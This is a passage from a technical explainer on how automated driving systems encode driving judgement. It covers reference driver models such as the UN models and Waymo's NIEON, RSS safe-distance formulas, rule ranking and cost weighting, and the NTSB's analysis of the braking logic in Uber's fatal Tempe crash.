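*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) was the first study to test either model on recorded emergencies, using cut-ins from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. An earlier test had used ordinary German motorway traffic, which contains few real conflicts.

A search of the SHRP2 database gave 685 cut-ins, only three of which were crashes. An earlier project had reviewed the first 209 near-crashes with usable data, which was as many as it had the resources for. Its reviewers cut these to 51. They excluded events in crawling traffic or on bends, harmless cut-ins, poor recordings, and distracted drivers. They also excluded drivers who steered instead of braking, because the UN models can't steer. No full record survives of how many events they removed for each reason.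 Olleja and colleagues dropped 11 more because the video was too poor or something hid part of the other car, and two because they couldn't identify when the driver began to respond, which left 38.

They then used counterfactual simulation, which means replaying a recorded event with one driver's response replaced:

1. Annotators drew a box around the other car in the video and marked the lane lines, which gave the car's position over time. Where the radar data were good enough, they used them to correct the distances.
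2. The researchers found the moment when the real driver's deceleration first reached 0.2 m/s², and treated it as the start of the response.
3. They deleted everything the driver did after that moment and kept the car at a constant speed instead.
4. They ran each UN model in the driver's place. The other car always followed its recorded path.

They also ran all 38 events with no response. The cars collided in 24 and missed each other in the other 14, so only the 24 can show whether a model can prevent a crash.

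| | Real drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking | – | 0.5 s later than the driver | 0.7 s earlier than the driver |
| Braked later than the driver | – | 27 events | 10 events |
| Typical position of the other car when braking began | 0.23 m short of the line | 0.24 m over the line | 0.30 m short of the line |
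| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In all three of the threshold model's crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, as the worked example suggests. The four events without a response ended harmlessly. In three of them, the other car was speeding up and the TTC never fell below 2 s after the delay.

The Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than 2 s before the human in five events, and in one it braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model is neither competent nor careful, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful.

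An overcautious reference driver can also distort the standard. Suppose a car wobbles slightly in its lane and then, two seconds later, darts across. The Fuzzy Safety Model may slow for the wobble and so avoid the crash by luck. The crash then counts as preventable, although a careful person would have ignored the wobble and been hit. To pass, an automated system would have to slow for such wobbles too.

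The researchers acknowledge that their sample may be biased. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders. Young drivers tend to notice hazards later, so an older group might have made the threshold model look even slower. The selection process could also have biased the sample in the opposite direction, because the SHRP2 search targeted harsh braking or steering and could have missed drivers who never reacted, and the reviewers excluded distracted drivers. The researchers also assumed that the real drivers were braking for the car cutting in rather than something else on the road.

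Two further points affect how far the results can be trusted. The drivers' response times ended when they reached a deceleration of 0.2 m/s², which lifting off the accelerator can produce, but the models' ended when they started to brake. Some of the half-second delay may come from this difference. The sample also contained only near-crashes, so the real drivers had no crashes, and any model that is sometimes slower and sometimes faster than people would look worse on crashes. This selection probably doesn't explain the result, though. Crashes made up about 0.4% of the 685 events the search found, compared with 8% of the threshold model's 38 runs. The gap is wide, although the comparison is rough because the reviewers had removed the harmless cut-ins.

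The threshold model's harder braking can make up for some of its delay. A driver who brakes half a second sooner but reaches only 5 m/s² needs less room than the model at a closing speed of 36 km/h, but more above about 53 km/h. So the model isn't worse than an ordinary driver in every cut-in, but its delay is the greatest disadvantage when the gap is short and the speeds are similar, which is common on a busy motorway.

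Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed. One of the studies in Olleja's thesis counts a lane change as started when sideways speed reaches 0.15 m/s, or when the car is moving towards the line and within 5 cm of it. This rule would help mainly with slow cut-ins. A car moving sideways at 1.5 m/s crosses the wandering zone in 0.25 s, so removing the zone saves only that much time and leaves the fixed 1.15 s delay. To match the people in the recordings, that delay would have to shrink as the situation becomes more urgent.

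### Waymo's driver who never looks away

The response time of Waymo's reference driver model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), depends on the situation. It is based on the relationship Engström and colleagues found between how quickly surprising evidence builds up and how soon people respond. The model therefore responds sooner to a car that swerves across abruptly than to one that drifts.

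NIEON is also scored on whichever of braking, swerving left or swerving right gives the best outcome. That is a large advantage in emergencies like the one Johnson and colleagues staged, where which way to swerve was clear only in hindsight. Kusano and colleagues give this advantage as one reason Waymo doesn't require its vehicles to beat NIEON in every scenario. Waymo instead compares results over groups of similar scenarios.

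To check that NIEON is a demanding standard, Waymo researchers reconstructed real fatal crashes in simulation. They put the model in the place of the road user who had to respond to someone else's surprising action. Kusano and colleagues report that the model removed 84% of the risk of serious injury in these simulations, by avoiding some crashes and making others less severe.

The 84% result shows that paying attention, responding promptly and choosing the right manoeuvre could prevent much of the harm in such crashes, at least for the responding driver. It doesn't show how safe Waymo's vehicles are, because it is a result for the reference driver. It is harder to say how much better NIEON is than a typical person, because fatal crashes include only cases where the crash wasn't avoided. The drivers may have been drunk, distracted or just unlucky, and almost any other attempt at the same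 situations would turn out better on average. Near-crashes have the opposite bias, since the driver always avoided the crash. A fair test of a reference driver needs both kinds of event, as Olleja and colleagues recommend for the UN models.

Some of NIEON's behaviour also rests on judgement. For example, Kusano and colleagues say that applying the model to certain scenarios takes expert opinion. Waymo both designed the standard and has to meet it, so an outside assessor would want to see those judgements.

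### Average, attentive, expert or best achievable

The choice of human driver can change who is blamed for the same crash. In the earlier cut-in, with a closing speed of 36 km/h, the threshold model needs a gap of 21 m to avoid a collision. A driver who responds half a second sooner and brakes equally hard needs 16 m, and a machine that responds in 0.2 s needs 11.5 m. If an automated vehicle hits a car that cut in 18 m ahead, its developer can blame the other driver under the first standard but not under the other two.

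**The average driver** is the simplest standard to justify. If a vehicle does less harm than the drivers it replaces, putting it on the road reduces harm, and waiting for something better leads to avoidable deaths. Safety engineers call this net reduction in harm a positive risk balance. But the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and many people would object to a vehicle that only matched it.

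The average is also awkward to use before release, because it is a crash rate rather than a description of how to drive. Wang and colleagues cite a calculation, based on fatal accidents in Germany, that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that a vehicle is about twice as safe as human drivers. A thousand cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need about 15 years to cover that distance.

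**The attentive driver** is the standard closest to what the law requires of people. Courts don't excuse a motorist for being as distracted as everyone else. This standard can also be used to judge individual cases, because engineers can simulate what an attentive person would have done. But attentive drivers are hard to find in the data, since recordings aren't labelled "competent" or "careful". Olleja and colleagues once proposed taking the 80th percentile of observed behaviour as a reasonably safe driver. That works for one measure, but few drivers qualify when several are combined. If a driver had to be in the top fifth on two unrelated measures, only 4% would qualify, and with three, fewer than 1%.

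Wang and colleagues favour **the expert driver**, arguing that data from skilled and experienced drivers make a more convincing reference. They take "careful" to mean noticing risk in good time and "competent" to mean handling a critical situation well, an ability that everyday driving rarely reveals. But drivers don't always have both qualities. Someone who can brake at the limit of the tyres' grip may still approach a blind junction too fast. As an alternative, Olleja mentions asking driving instructors to drive the way they teach and building the standard from that. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would capture what society expects of drivers, including the habits that prevent emergencies.

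**The best achievable driver** combines the strongest performance on every measure. NIEON tends toward this standard, and Olleja classes its unbroken attention as superhuman. The argument for the standard is that machines don't get tired or look at their phones, so it shouldn't allow for those failings. The argument against it is that it could delay a vehicle that would already prevent many deaths, because the vehicle falls short of a driver who doesn't exist.

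Much of this disagreement disappears if each standard is used to answer a different question. The average driver is a suitable benchmark for judging statistically whether a whole fleet does more good than harm, while the attentive driver is better for judging whether a vehicle should have avoided a particular crash. A developer needs to answer both questions, because a good overall record can hide a dangerous weakness, such as poor responses to cyclists. Kusano and colleagues make a similar argument for combining a reference driver with results over groups of scenarios. Expert data are most useful for specifying how hard the attentive driver should brake or steer after deciding to do so.

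The remaining disagreement is about values. If an automated vehicle has a crash that it could easily have avoided but an attentive person could not, it still meets the attentive-driver standard. The victim's family may reasonably ask why the vehicle wasn't judged by its own abilities.

### Doing without a reference driver

Another option is to specify how the vehicle must behave without reference to a human driver. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the distances a vehicle must keep so that it never causes a collision. If every road user obeyed them, there would be no crashes. Assessors can check such rules directly, without guessing what a person would have noticed or when.

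However, somebody still has to choose the response time RSS uses and how hard it assumes other vehicles might brake. Olleja notes that researchers have repeatedly found its original settings too cautious. A strict no-crash rule is especially impractical in a narrow street lined with parked cars. To stop for a child who steps out 3 m ahead, a car that responds in 0.2 s and brakes at 8 m/s² can't be going faster than about 20 km/h, and it would have to hold that speed past every parked car. Most careful drivers go faster and accept a small risk. A rule that permits the same still uses human behaviour as the measure of acceptable risk, though less openly.

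UN News (2026) reports that the UN's newer rules for automated driving systems keep the comparison with a competent human driver. A proposed passage for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let the manufacturer choose a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or a combination of the two, without presuming any approach better. The manufacturer would have to explain how it determined what a competent and careful driver is, allow for national differences, and select and interpret any data on human drivers appropriately.

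This flexibility avoids writing another doubtful figure like 1.15 s into law, and it lets better models replace worse ones without an amendment. But two manufacturers could meet the same legal wording by assuming different drivers, one who needs 21 m and one who needs 16 m. The assessor would have to notice the difference and decide whether the slower driver is good enough.

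## Writing the judgement by hand as rules, thresholds and costs

A reference driver sets the standard a vehicle must reach, but engineers still have to specify how the vehicle should drive. When they do this by hand, they mostly use thresholds, rules and costs. A threshold triggers an action when a measurement passes a set value. A rule forbids certain actions or situations, and a cost lets the planner weigh one drawback against another. Someone has to choose the numbers in all three, and a small change in one can determine whether the car brakes.

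### A threshold for braking

The simplest emergency rule is to brake fully once the time to collision (TTC) drops below a fixed value. The lowest TTC at which braking can still prevent the collision is the stopping distance divided by the closing speed *v*:

$$\text{TTC}_{\min} = t_r + \frac{v}{2b}$$

Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. With a response time of 0.2 s and braking at 8 m/s², a car can avoid a crash only if it triggers full braking when the time to collision is at least 0.5 s at a closing speed of 20 km/h, 1.1 s at 50 km/h and 1.9 s at 100 km/h. A threshold of 1.1 s is therefore much too late for a stationary lorry on a fast road. A threshold of 2 s is early enough for the lorry, but it also makes the car brake fully when it rolls towards a queue at 20 km/h and is still 11 m away. Nearly all of that braking would be unnecessary.

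A trigger that depends on speed is better. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a check whose trigger distance is the sum of the distance travelled during the reaction delay, the braking distance at a constant 7.0 m/s² and a margin for control errors. If we assume a delay of 0.2 s and a margin of 1 m, the check would trigger 18 m from an obstacle at 50 km/h and 62 m away at 100 km/h.

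The car may still be wrong about whether there is an obstacle at all. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *H* the harm of failing to brake for a real one and *U* the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*U*, which means

$$p > \frac{U}{U + H}$$

The right threshold for braking depends on what the object might be. If hitting it would be a thousand times worse than an unneeded stop, the car should brake even when the probability that the object is there is only 0.1%. For a plastic bag, *H* is close to zero, and the car should carry on however likely it is that the bag is there.

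Real hazards are rare, so a cautious threshold causes many needless stops. A detector might catch 99% of real hazards and raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations. If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real hazard it catches. Under the formula, the car should still brake at each alarm, because the 9% chance that the hazard is real is far above the 0.1% threshold. But passengers would endure ten needless violent stops for every necessary one, and some of those stops would cause rear-end crashes.

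Better evidence reduces both kinds of error. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* has a separate check for each of three sensor channels. If three such channels each had the error rates above, and a developer required two of them to agree, missed hazards and false alarms would both fall to about 0.03%. This works only if the channels fail independently, but heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time.

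### A safe following distance, term by term

A threshold reacts to danger, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to keep the car out of it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They wanted to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics, starting from five common-sense rules:

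1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first of these can be expressed as a following distance. The calculation assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might, and that the car behind is slow to notice. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), it goes as follows.

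1. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* of 0.5 s, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time. It covers *v<sub>r</sub>ρ* + ½*aρ*², which is 10 m + 0.25 m.
2. By then it is doing *v<sub>r</sub>* + *aρ*, or 21 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 21²/(2 × 4), or 55.1 m, to stop.
3. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 m.
4. The gap has to make up the difference, 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, which is 40.4 m.

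In symbols, with *b<sub>r</sub>* for the rear car's braking and *b<sub>f</sub>* for the front car's:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

If the answer is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Assuming that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 cuts its braking distance to 36.75 m and nearly halves the safe gap, to 22 m. With cars 4.5 m long, a lane could then carry about 2,700 cars an hour, up from about 1,600 at the longer gap.

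The closer gap commits the car to harder braking. When the gap becomes too short, RSS requires a "proper response", in which the rear car must brake at *b<sub>r</sub>* or harder once the response time is over. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes *b<sub>r</sub>* as the maximum comfortable braking rate. If a developer sets it to 6 m/s², the car must brake at least that hard, even in situations that may turn out harmless. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the car couldn't brake that hard, because the tyres allow only 5.9 m/s².

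RSS is appealing because it comes with a proof. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car makes the proper response, which by the calculation above either restores a safe gap or stops the car short of the one in front. The same reasoning applies to each later unsafe moment, so the proof covers the whole journey. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the aim as a set of rules that make avoiding collisions a mathematical theorem.

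The theorem holds only while its assumptions do. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops far more sharply than at 8 m/s², and the car behind may hit it despite having kept its distance, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. Assuming the front car can brake harder makes the proof cover more real events, but it also makes the car behind drive more defensively. They argue that regulators should settle the values.

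### Who decides how hard the other car might brake

The two regulations that IEEE, an engineering standards body, cited as precedents show how little agreement there was on braking. According to IEEE (2022), Germany's rules let a system assume that vehicles ahead brake at up to 10 m/s². The UN's motorway regulation instead sets a figure for the automated car itself, classing any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised draft European rules for referring to "harsh braking" without defining it, which left each manufacturer free to assume something different. Its example of excessive caution is a car that allows for the possibility that the vehicle ahead is a racing car that can brake at 4 g.

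The table shows what such choices do to the RSS gap for the two cars at 20 m/s.

| Assumed braking of the front car | Gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if it brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² (the UN's Fuzzy Safety Model) | 36.8 m | 18.4 m |
| 8 m/s² (the example above) | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |
| 10 m/s² (Germany's rules) | 45.4 m | 27.0 m |
| 39 m/s² (a racing car at 4 g) | 60.3 m | 41.9 m |
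| Stops instantly | 65.4 m | 47.0 m |

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out which assumptions a developer must make about how other road users might behave. For each of a set of common situations, it lists the behaviours the developer must put limits on. When the automated car follows another vehicle, the only limit is on how hard that vehicle might brake. When another car follows the automated car, the limits are on how much it might accelerate, how weakly it might brake and how long its driver might take to respond. For a pedestrian crossing the road, they include limits on the person's speed and how quickly they might change direction.

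The limits must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. But the standard gives the limits as symbols and leaves the numbers to the developer. IEEE's presentation called it the only standard to provide a framework for acceptable risk. That description is generous, because the standard doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. An assessor who knows which assumptions to ask about can still use it to compare two manufacturers' answers.

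Defensible assumptions about pedestrian speed vary widely. IEEE's review of earlier research found average walking speeds of around 1.5 m/s, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and an extreme of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. Someone 3 m from the car's path would reach it in 2 s at walking pace, 0.65 s at 4.6 m/s and 0.24 s at a sprint. In those times a car at 50 km/h covers 28 m, 9 m and 3 m. The car needs about 15 m to stop even with a 0.2 s response, so it could stop in time for the walker but not at either of the faster pedestrian speeds.

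Measuring real traffic doesn't settle which values to use either. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes values for the standard's parameters from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. For each situation, it uses the most extreme value in the recordings. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by a lead vehicle was 2.01 m/s².

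This describes three calm hours well but would be a dangerous assumption. Under it, a rear car with the same response as before and braking of 4 m/s² would need a gap of only 1.5 m, and would hit the front car the first time the front car braked hard. (The RSS formula gives zero here, because its proof relies on the front car braking harder than the rear one.) The largest value in a small sample will nearly always miss the rare event that the limit is supposed to cover.

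IEEE has since added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, for identifying suitable values in a given situation and checking them against the output of the model that uses them (IEEE, 2024). IEEE's working group on behavioural safety also states that IEEE 2846 doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian, and that following it doesn't guarantee a safe system.

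### When two rules conflict

Rules can demand incompatible things. A car may have to cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian, or brake harder than its comfort limit allows. One solution is to rank the rules, for example:

1. Don't hit a person.
2. Don't hit a vehicle or other object.
3. Stay within the lane markings.
4. Keep the ride comfortable.
5. Don't lose time.

The planner compares its possible manoeuvres on the top rule and keeps only those that do best. It then compares the remaining ones on the next rule, and continues down the list until one is left. If braking in the lane would hit the pedestrian and swerving into an empty lane would not, the planner chooses the swerve at the first step, before it reaches the rule about the solid line.

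Ranked rules are easy to read and debate, which is useful because lawyers and the public may want to examine the judgement they express. Ranking works well when each rule has a yes-or-no answer. But risk comes in degrees, and two manoeuvres almost never carry exactly the same risk. A strict ranking with risk at the top would therefore settle almost every choice on risk alone, so the car would wait behind a cyclist for ten minutes to avoid an extra risk of one in a billion.

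Ignoring small differences in risk, the obvious repair, can make the planner's preferences circular. Suppose it treats risks within 0.5 in ten million of each other as equal, and then prefers the quicker plan. Plan A has a risk of 1.0 in ten million, plan B 1.4 and plan C 1.8, and the riskier plans are quicker. B beats A because their risks count as equal and B is quicker. C beats B for the same reason, but A beats C because that difference in risk is too large to ignore. A fixed limit on risk avoids this problem, though someone has to choose it. Any plan with a risk below the limit passes, and the planner chooses among those plans using the remaining rules.

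The way the RSS rules are written avoids many conflicts between them. In the simplest form of RSS, on a single-lane road, each nearby car only sets a maximum on how much the automated car may accelerate or a minimum on how hard it must brake, so meeting the strictest of these limits satisfies all the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would no longer hold if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because a car braking ahead would require it to slow down.

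Rules can also permit actions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as a set of obligations and permissions, under which a car must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively. This permission matters on a busy road, where a car whose rules only covered what to avoid might never find a gap it could enter.

### Adding up the costs

Many planners use a weighted cost instead of a ranking. They score each possible plan on several drawbacks, multiply each score by a weight and choose the plan with the lowest total:

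$$J = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n$$

Suppose a car is stuck behind a cyclist, and the opposite lane, across a solid line, is empty. Waiting takes 30 s and adds 30 points, at 1 point a second. Overtaking adds 10 points for crossing the line and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a serious collision. If a collision is scored at 5 million points, the risk adds 5, and the car overtakes because 15 points is less than 30. If a collision is scored at 25 million and nothing else changes, the risk adds 25, overtaking totals 35, and the car waits.

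A weighted cost can account for degrees of risk, but it also lets enough small benefits outweigh a serious harm. For example, even a car with cautiously chosen weights would overtake if the delay were long enough. Engineers therefore often write the most important requirements as constraints, which the plan must satisfy, and use costs to choose among the plans that remain.

Sarah Thornton's 2018 Stanford University thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, links the choice between constraints and costs to moral philosophy. Rules and constraints correspond to deontology, which judges an action by whether it respects a duty, and costs correspond to consequentialism, which judges it by its results. An engineer who chooses between a constraint and a cost is therefore taking a moral position, perhaps without noticing, though the comparison doesn't show which is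 right for a given requirement.

Thornton and her Stanford colleague Chris Gerdes have argued against treating traffic laws as hard constraints, because human drivers treat most of them as somewhat flexible. Nearly everyone would cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van, for example. But if a law is written as a cost, the car will break it whenever obeying it would have a higher total cost, so regulators may want a say in how that cost is set.

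### Slowing down for a pedestrian who may not be there

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) shows how an engineer turns values into numbers, and how the result can go wrong. A large parked vehicle hides part of a crosswalk on a two-lane road, and the automated car has to steer around the parked vehicle without knowing whether someone is crossing behind it.

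Thornton modelled this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning method for situations in which the planner can't see everything that matters. It keeps an estimate of how likely it is that a pedestrian is crossing, and updates the estimate from two observations: how much of the road ahead is out of sight, and whether the sensors have detected anyone. It then chooses a speed between zero and 100% of the normal speed, in steps of 10%. Thornton set the scores by hand:

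| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Reaching the end of the path | +100 |
| Failing to yield to a pedestrian who is crossing | −50 |
| Driving faster than 6 m/s (22 km/h) when no crossing pedestrian is visible | −5 |

From 6 m/s, a car that responds in 0.2 s and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 3.5 m, so the speed is sensible. The relative sizes of the scores are harder to defend. Thornton describes the speeding penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the penalty for a collision, but the list has no separate collision penalty, and the penalty for not yielding is only ten times the speeding penalty. The reward for finishing the trip is twice the penalty for one failure to yield. These figures don't make the car reckless by themselves, because a penalty can apply again at every step, but they show how hard it is to predict behaviour from a short list of scores.

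In simulation, the planner was too cautious. With a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, it slowed the car to about 2 m/s, and the car then got stuck. The steering software planned a shorter distance ahead at low speed, and from so close it could no longer find a way around the vehicle. Under a simpler rule, which reduced speed in proportion to how much of the road was out of sight, the car got past but narrowly missed the pedestrian. It sped up as the view opened, because the rule did not allow for someone being hidden there.

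The planner's mathematics may also have contributed. To keep the calculation manageable, Thornton assumed that everything would become visible at the next step, reasoning that the car's actions don't gather information. But careful drivers edge forward to get a better view when their view of a crosswalk is blocked, and a planner built on that assumption assigns no value to doing so.

In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018), Thornton, Lewis and colleagues approached the same problem iteratively. Value-sensitive design starts by asking whom a technology affects and what they care about, such as safety, legality and getting somewhere on time. The engineers translate those values into specifications, build and test the result, and revise the specifications. Their first version, also a partially observable Markov decision process, ran in real time on an experimental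 car on a closed course. The method gives people other than the programmer a chance to object to the weight given to a pedestrian's safety, though it won't produce the correct weight.

### Where the weights come from

Engineers usually set weights by trial and error. They run the planner through test situations, watch for behaviour that looks wrong, adjust a weight and run everything again. They use their expert judgement to decide what looks wrong. Weights tuned this way may fit the test situations and little else. Thornton gives this as a reason not to tune the simpler rule further, since a version adjusted to pass this crosswalk might not work at another.

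Engineers can instead infer the weights from skilled driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning or inverse optimal control. They assume that a good driver is already minimising some cost, and search for weights that give the driver's actual choices a lower cost than the alternatives.

A single choice of speed can give a rough range. Suppose a driver slows from 50 to 40 km/h for the 100 m past a row of parked vans, which adds 1.8 s. If slowing cuts the chance of a serious collision from two in a million to one in a million, the driver is acting as if a collision were at least as bad as 1.8 million seconds of delay, or 21 days. The driver doesn't slow further to 30 km/h, which would add another 3 s and cut the risk by another 0.5 in a million, so the upper limit is 6 million seconds, or 69 days. Many such choices, at different speeds and on different roads, would narrow the range.

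The method is attractive because drivers can show a trade-off that they couldn't put into words. But its results can be wrong if the list of costs is incomplete. If the driver slowed because of a speed camera and the list doesn't include speed cameras, the calculation overestimates the driver's concern for pedestrians. The method also needs a figure for the risk, and drivers don't know the true one. Everyday driving is also weak evidence of how to act in emergencies, in which the driver may have had no time to weigh anything. Weights inferred from calm traffic may be a reasonable guide to how fast to pass a parked van, but they are a poor guide to whether to brake at full force for an uncertain object.

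### The rule that held back the brakes in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The system was driving, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

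Uber's engineers had written a rule for emergencies, which worked like this:

1. A situation was an emergency if preventing a collision would take braking of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³.
2. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave the operator no alert.
3. If braking within the two limits could prevent the collision after that second, the system braked, up to those limits.
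4. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

Uber told investigators that it used the pause because the system, still in development, sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist. Without the pause, the car might have made violent manoeuvres unnecessarily. This worry was reasonable, since in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars while they were driving themselves, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though that count includes rear-end crashes from any cause. Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

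The rule helped least in the most dangerous situations. At 70 km/h the car travels about 19 m in a second. If avoiding a collision already required more than the permitted braking, it would require even more after the pause, unless the hazard had moved away or had never existed. Step 3 therefore helped mainly in emergencies that had eased by themselves, and the serious ones went to step 4.

The system's records show how the last six seconds went.

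| Time before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detected the woman and the system classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system treated as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object. The predicted path switched between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
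| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The system classified her as a bicycle, first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | She was an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | She was a bicycle, fully in the car's path. Steering around her was no longer possible, and the one-second pause began |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The pause ended. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
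| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

Other written rules had already delayed braking. Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When radar first detected her, she was about 107 m away, and braking at less than 2 m/s² would have stopped the car in time.

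By the time the emergency rule applied, the car was about 22 m from her. A rough calculation shows what braking from that moment could still have done.

| Braking from 1.2 s before the impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Uber's limits, 7 m/s² and a jerk of 5 m/s³ | 56 km/h |
| 7 m/s² and a jerk of 20 m/s³ | 38 km/h |
| 9 m/s², reached in half a second | 27 km/h |

The last row uses the average braking that Tempe police judged the car capable of on that road. Removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed by only 7 km/h, because at a jerk of 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s². The jerk limit added more to the severity of the impact than the pause did. It was a limit suited to passenger comfort, but it had become part of the definition of an emergency. A limit of 20 m/s³ would have cut the energy of the impact to about a third, which could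 have meant injury instead of death.

The car's other safeguards were also missing. Volvo had fitted it with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017.

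The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against their complacency, and it traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

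The NTSB accepted that a brief pause before braking may be reasonable in a system that is expected to make mistakes. It objected to combining the pause with not braking when a crash was unavoidable, which left the operator as almost the only protection. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software had no rule for this hazard.

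Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December. By then it had removed the pause and let the system brake in an emergency even when braking could only soften the impact. It had also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The system now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car again carried two people. When Uber replayed the crash data through the new software, the system recognised the woman 4.5 s before the original impact and started braking more than 4 s before it. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version contained other changes too, so the replay can't show how much each one helped.

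Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop, compared with 45 mph (72 km/h) in Tempe. With a 0.2 s response and braking at 7 m/s², the system must decide to brake at least 1.0 s before a collision to stop in time at 25 mph, and 1.6 s before at 45 mph. The lower speed therefore leaves 0.6 s more to determine whether a hazard is real, so Uber's result doesn't show that the system could have done without the pause at 45 mph.

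## Learning the judgement from driving data

Developers can train a control policy to copy recorded driving instead of writing rules, thresholds and penalties by hand. Nobody then has to decide in advance that a jerk above 5 m/s³ means an emergency. But people still choose whose driving the policy copies, which recordings count most and what the policy is penalised for, and these choices are harder to find than a written rule.

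Vehicles on public roads already use learned planning. Tesla's 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software say that a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by training. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that a learned model proposes its robotaxis' paths and a separate onboard layer checks them. Public accounts like these are brief and don't show how much of an emergency response comes from the network and how much from the checks around it.

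### What the training minimises

A demonstration supplies many pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that the driver took in it. In the simplest kind of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the policy *π* to make a "loss" as small as possible. The loss measures how far the policy's actions are from the driver's. One common choice is the average squared difference:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\pi(s_i) - a_i\big)^2$$

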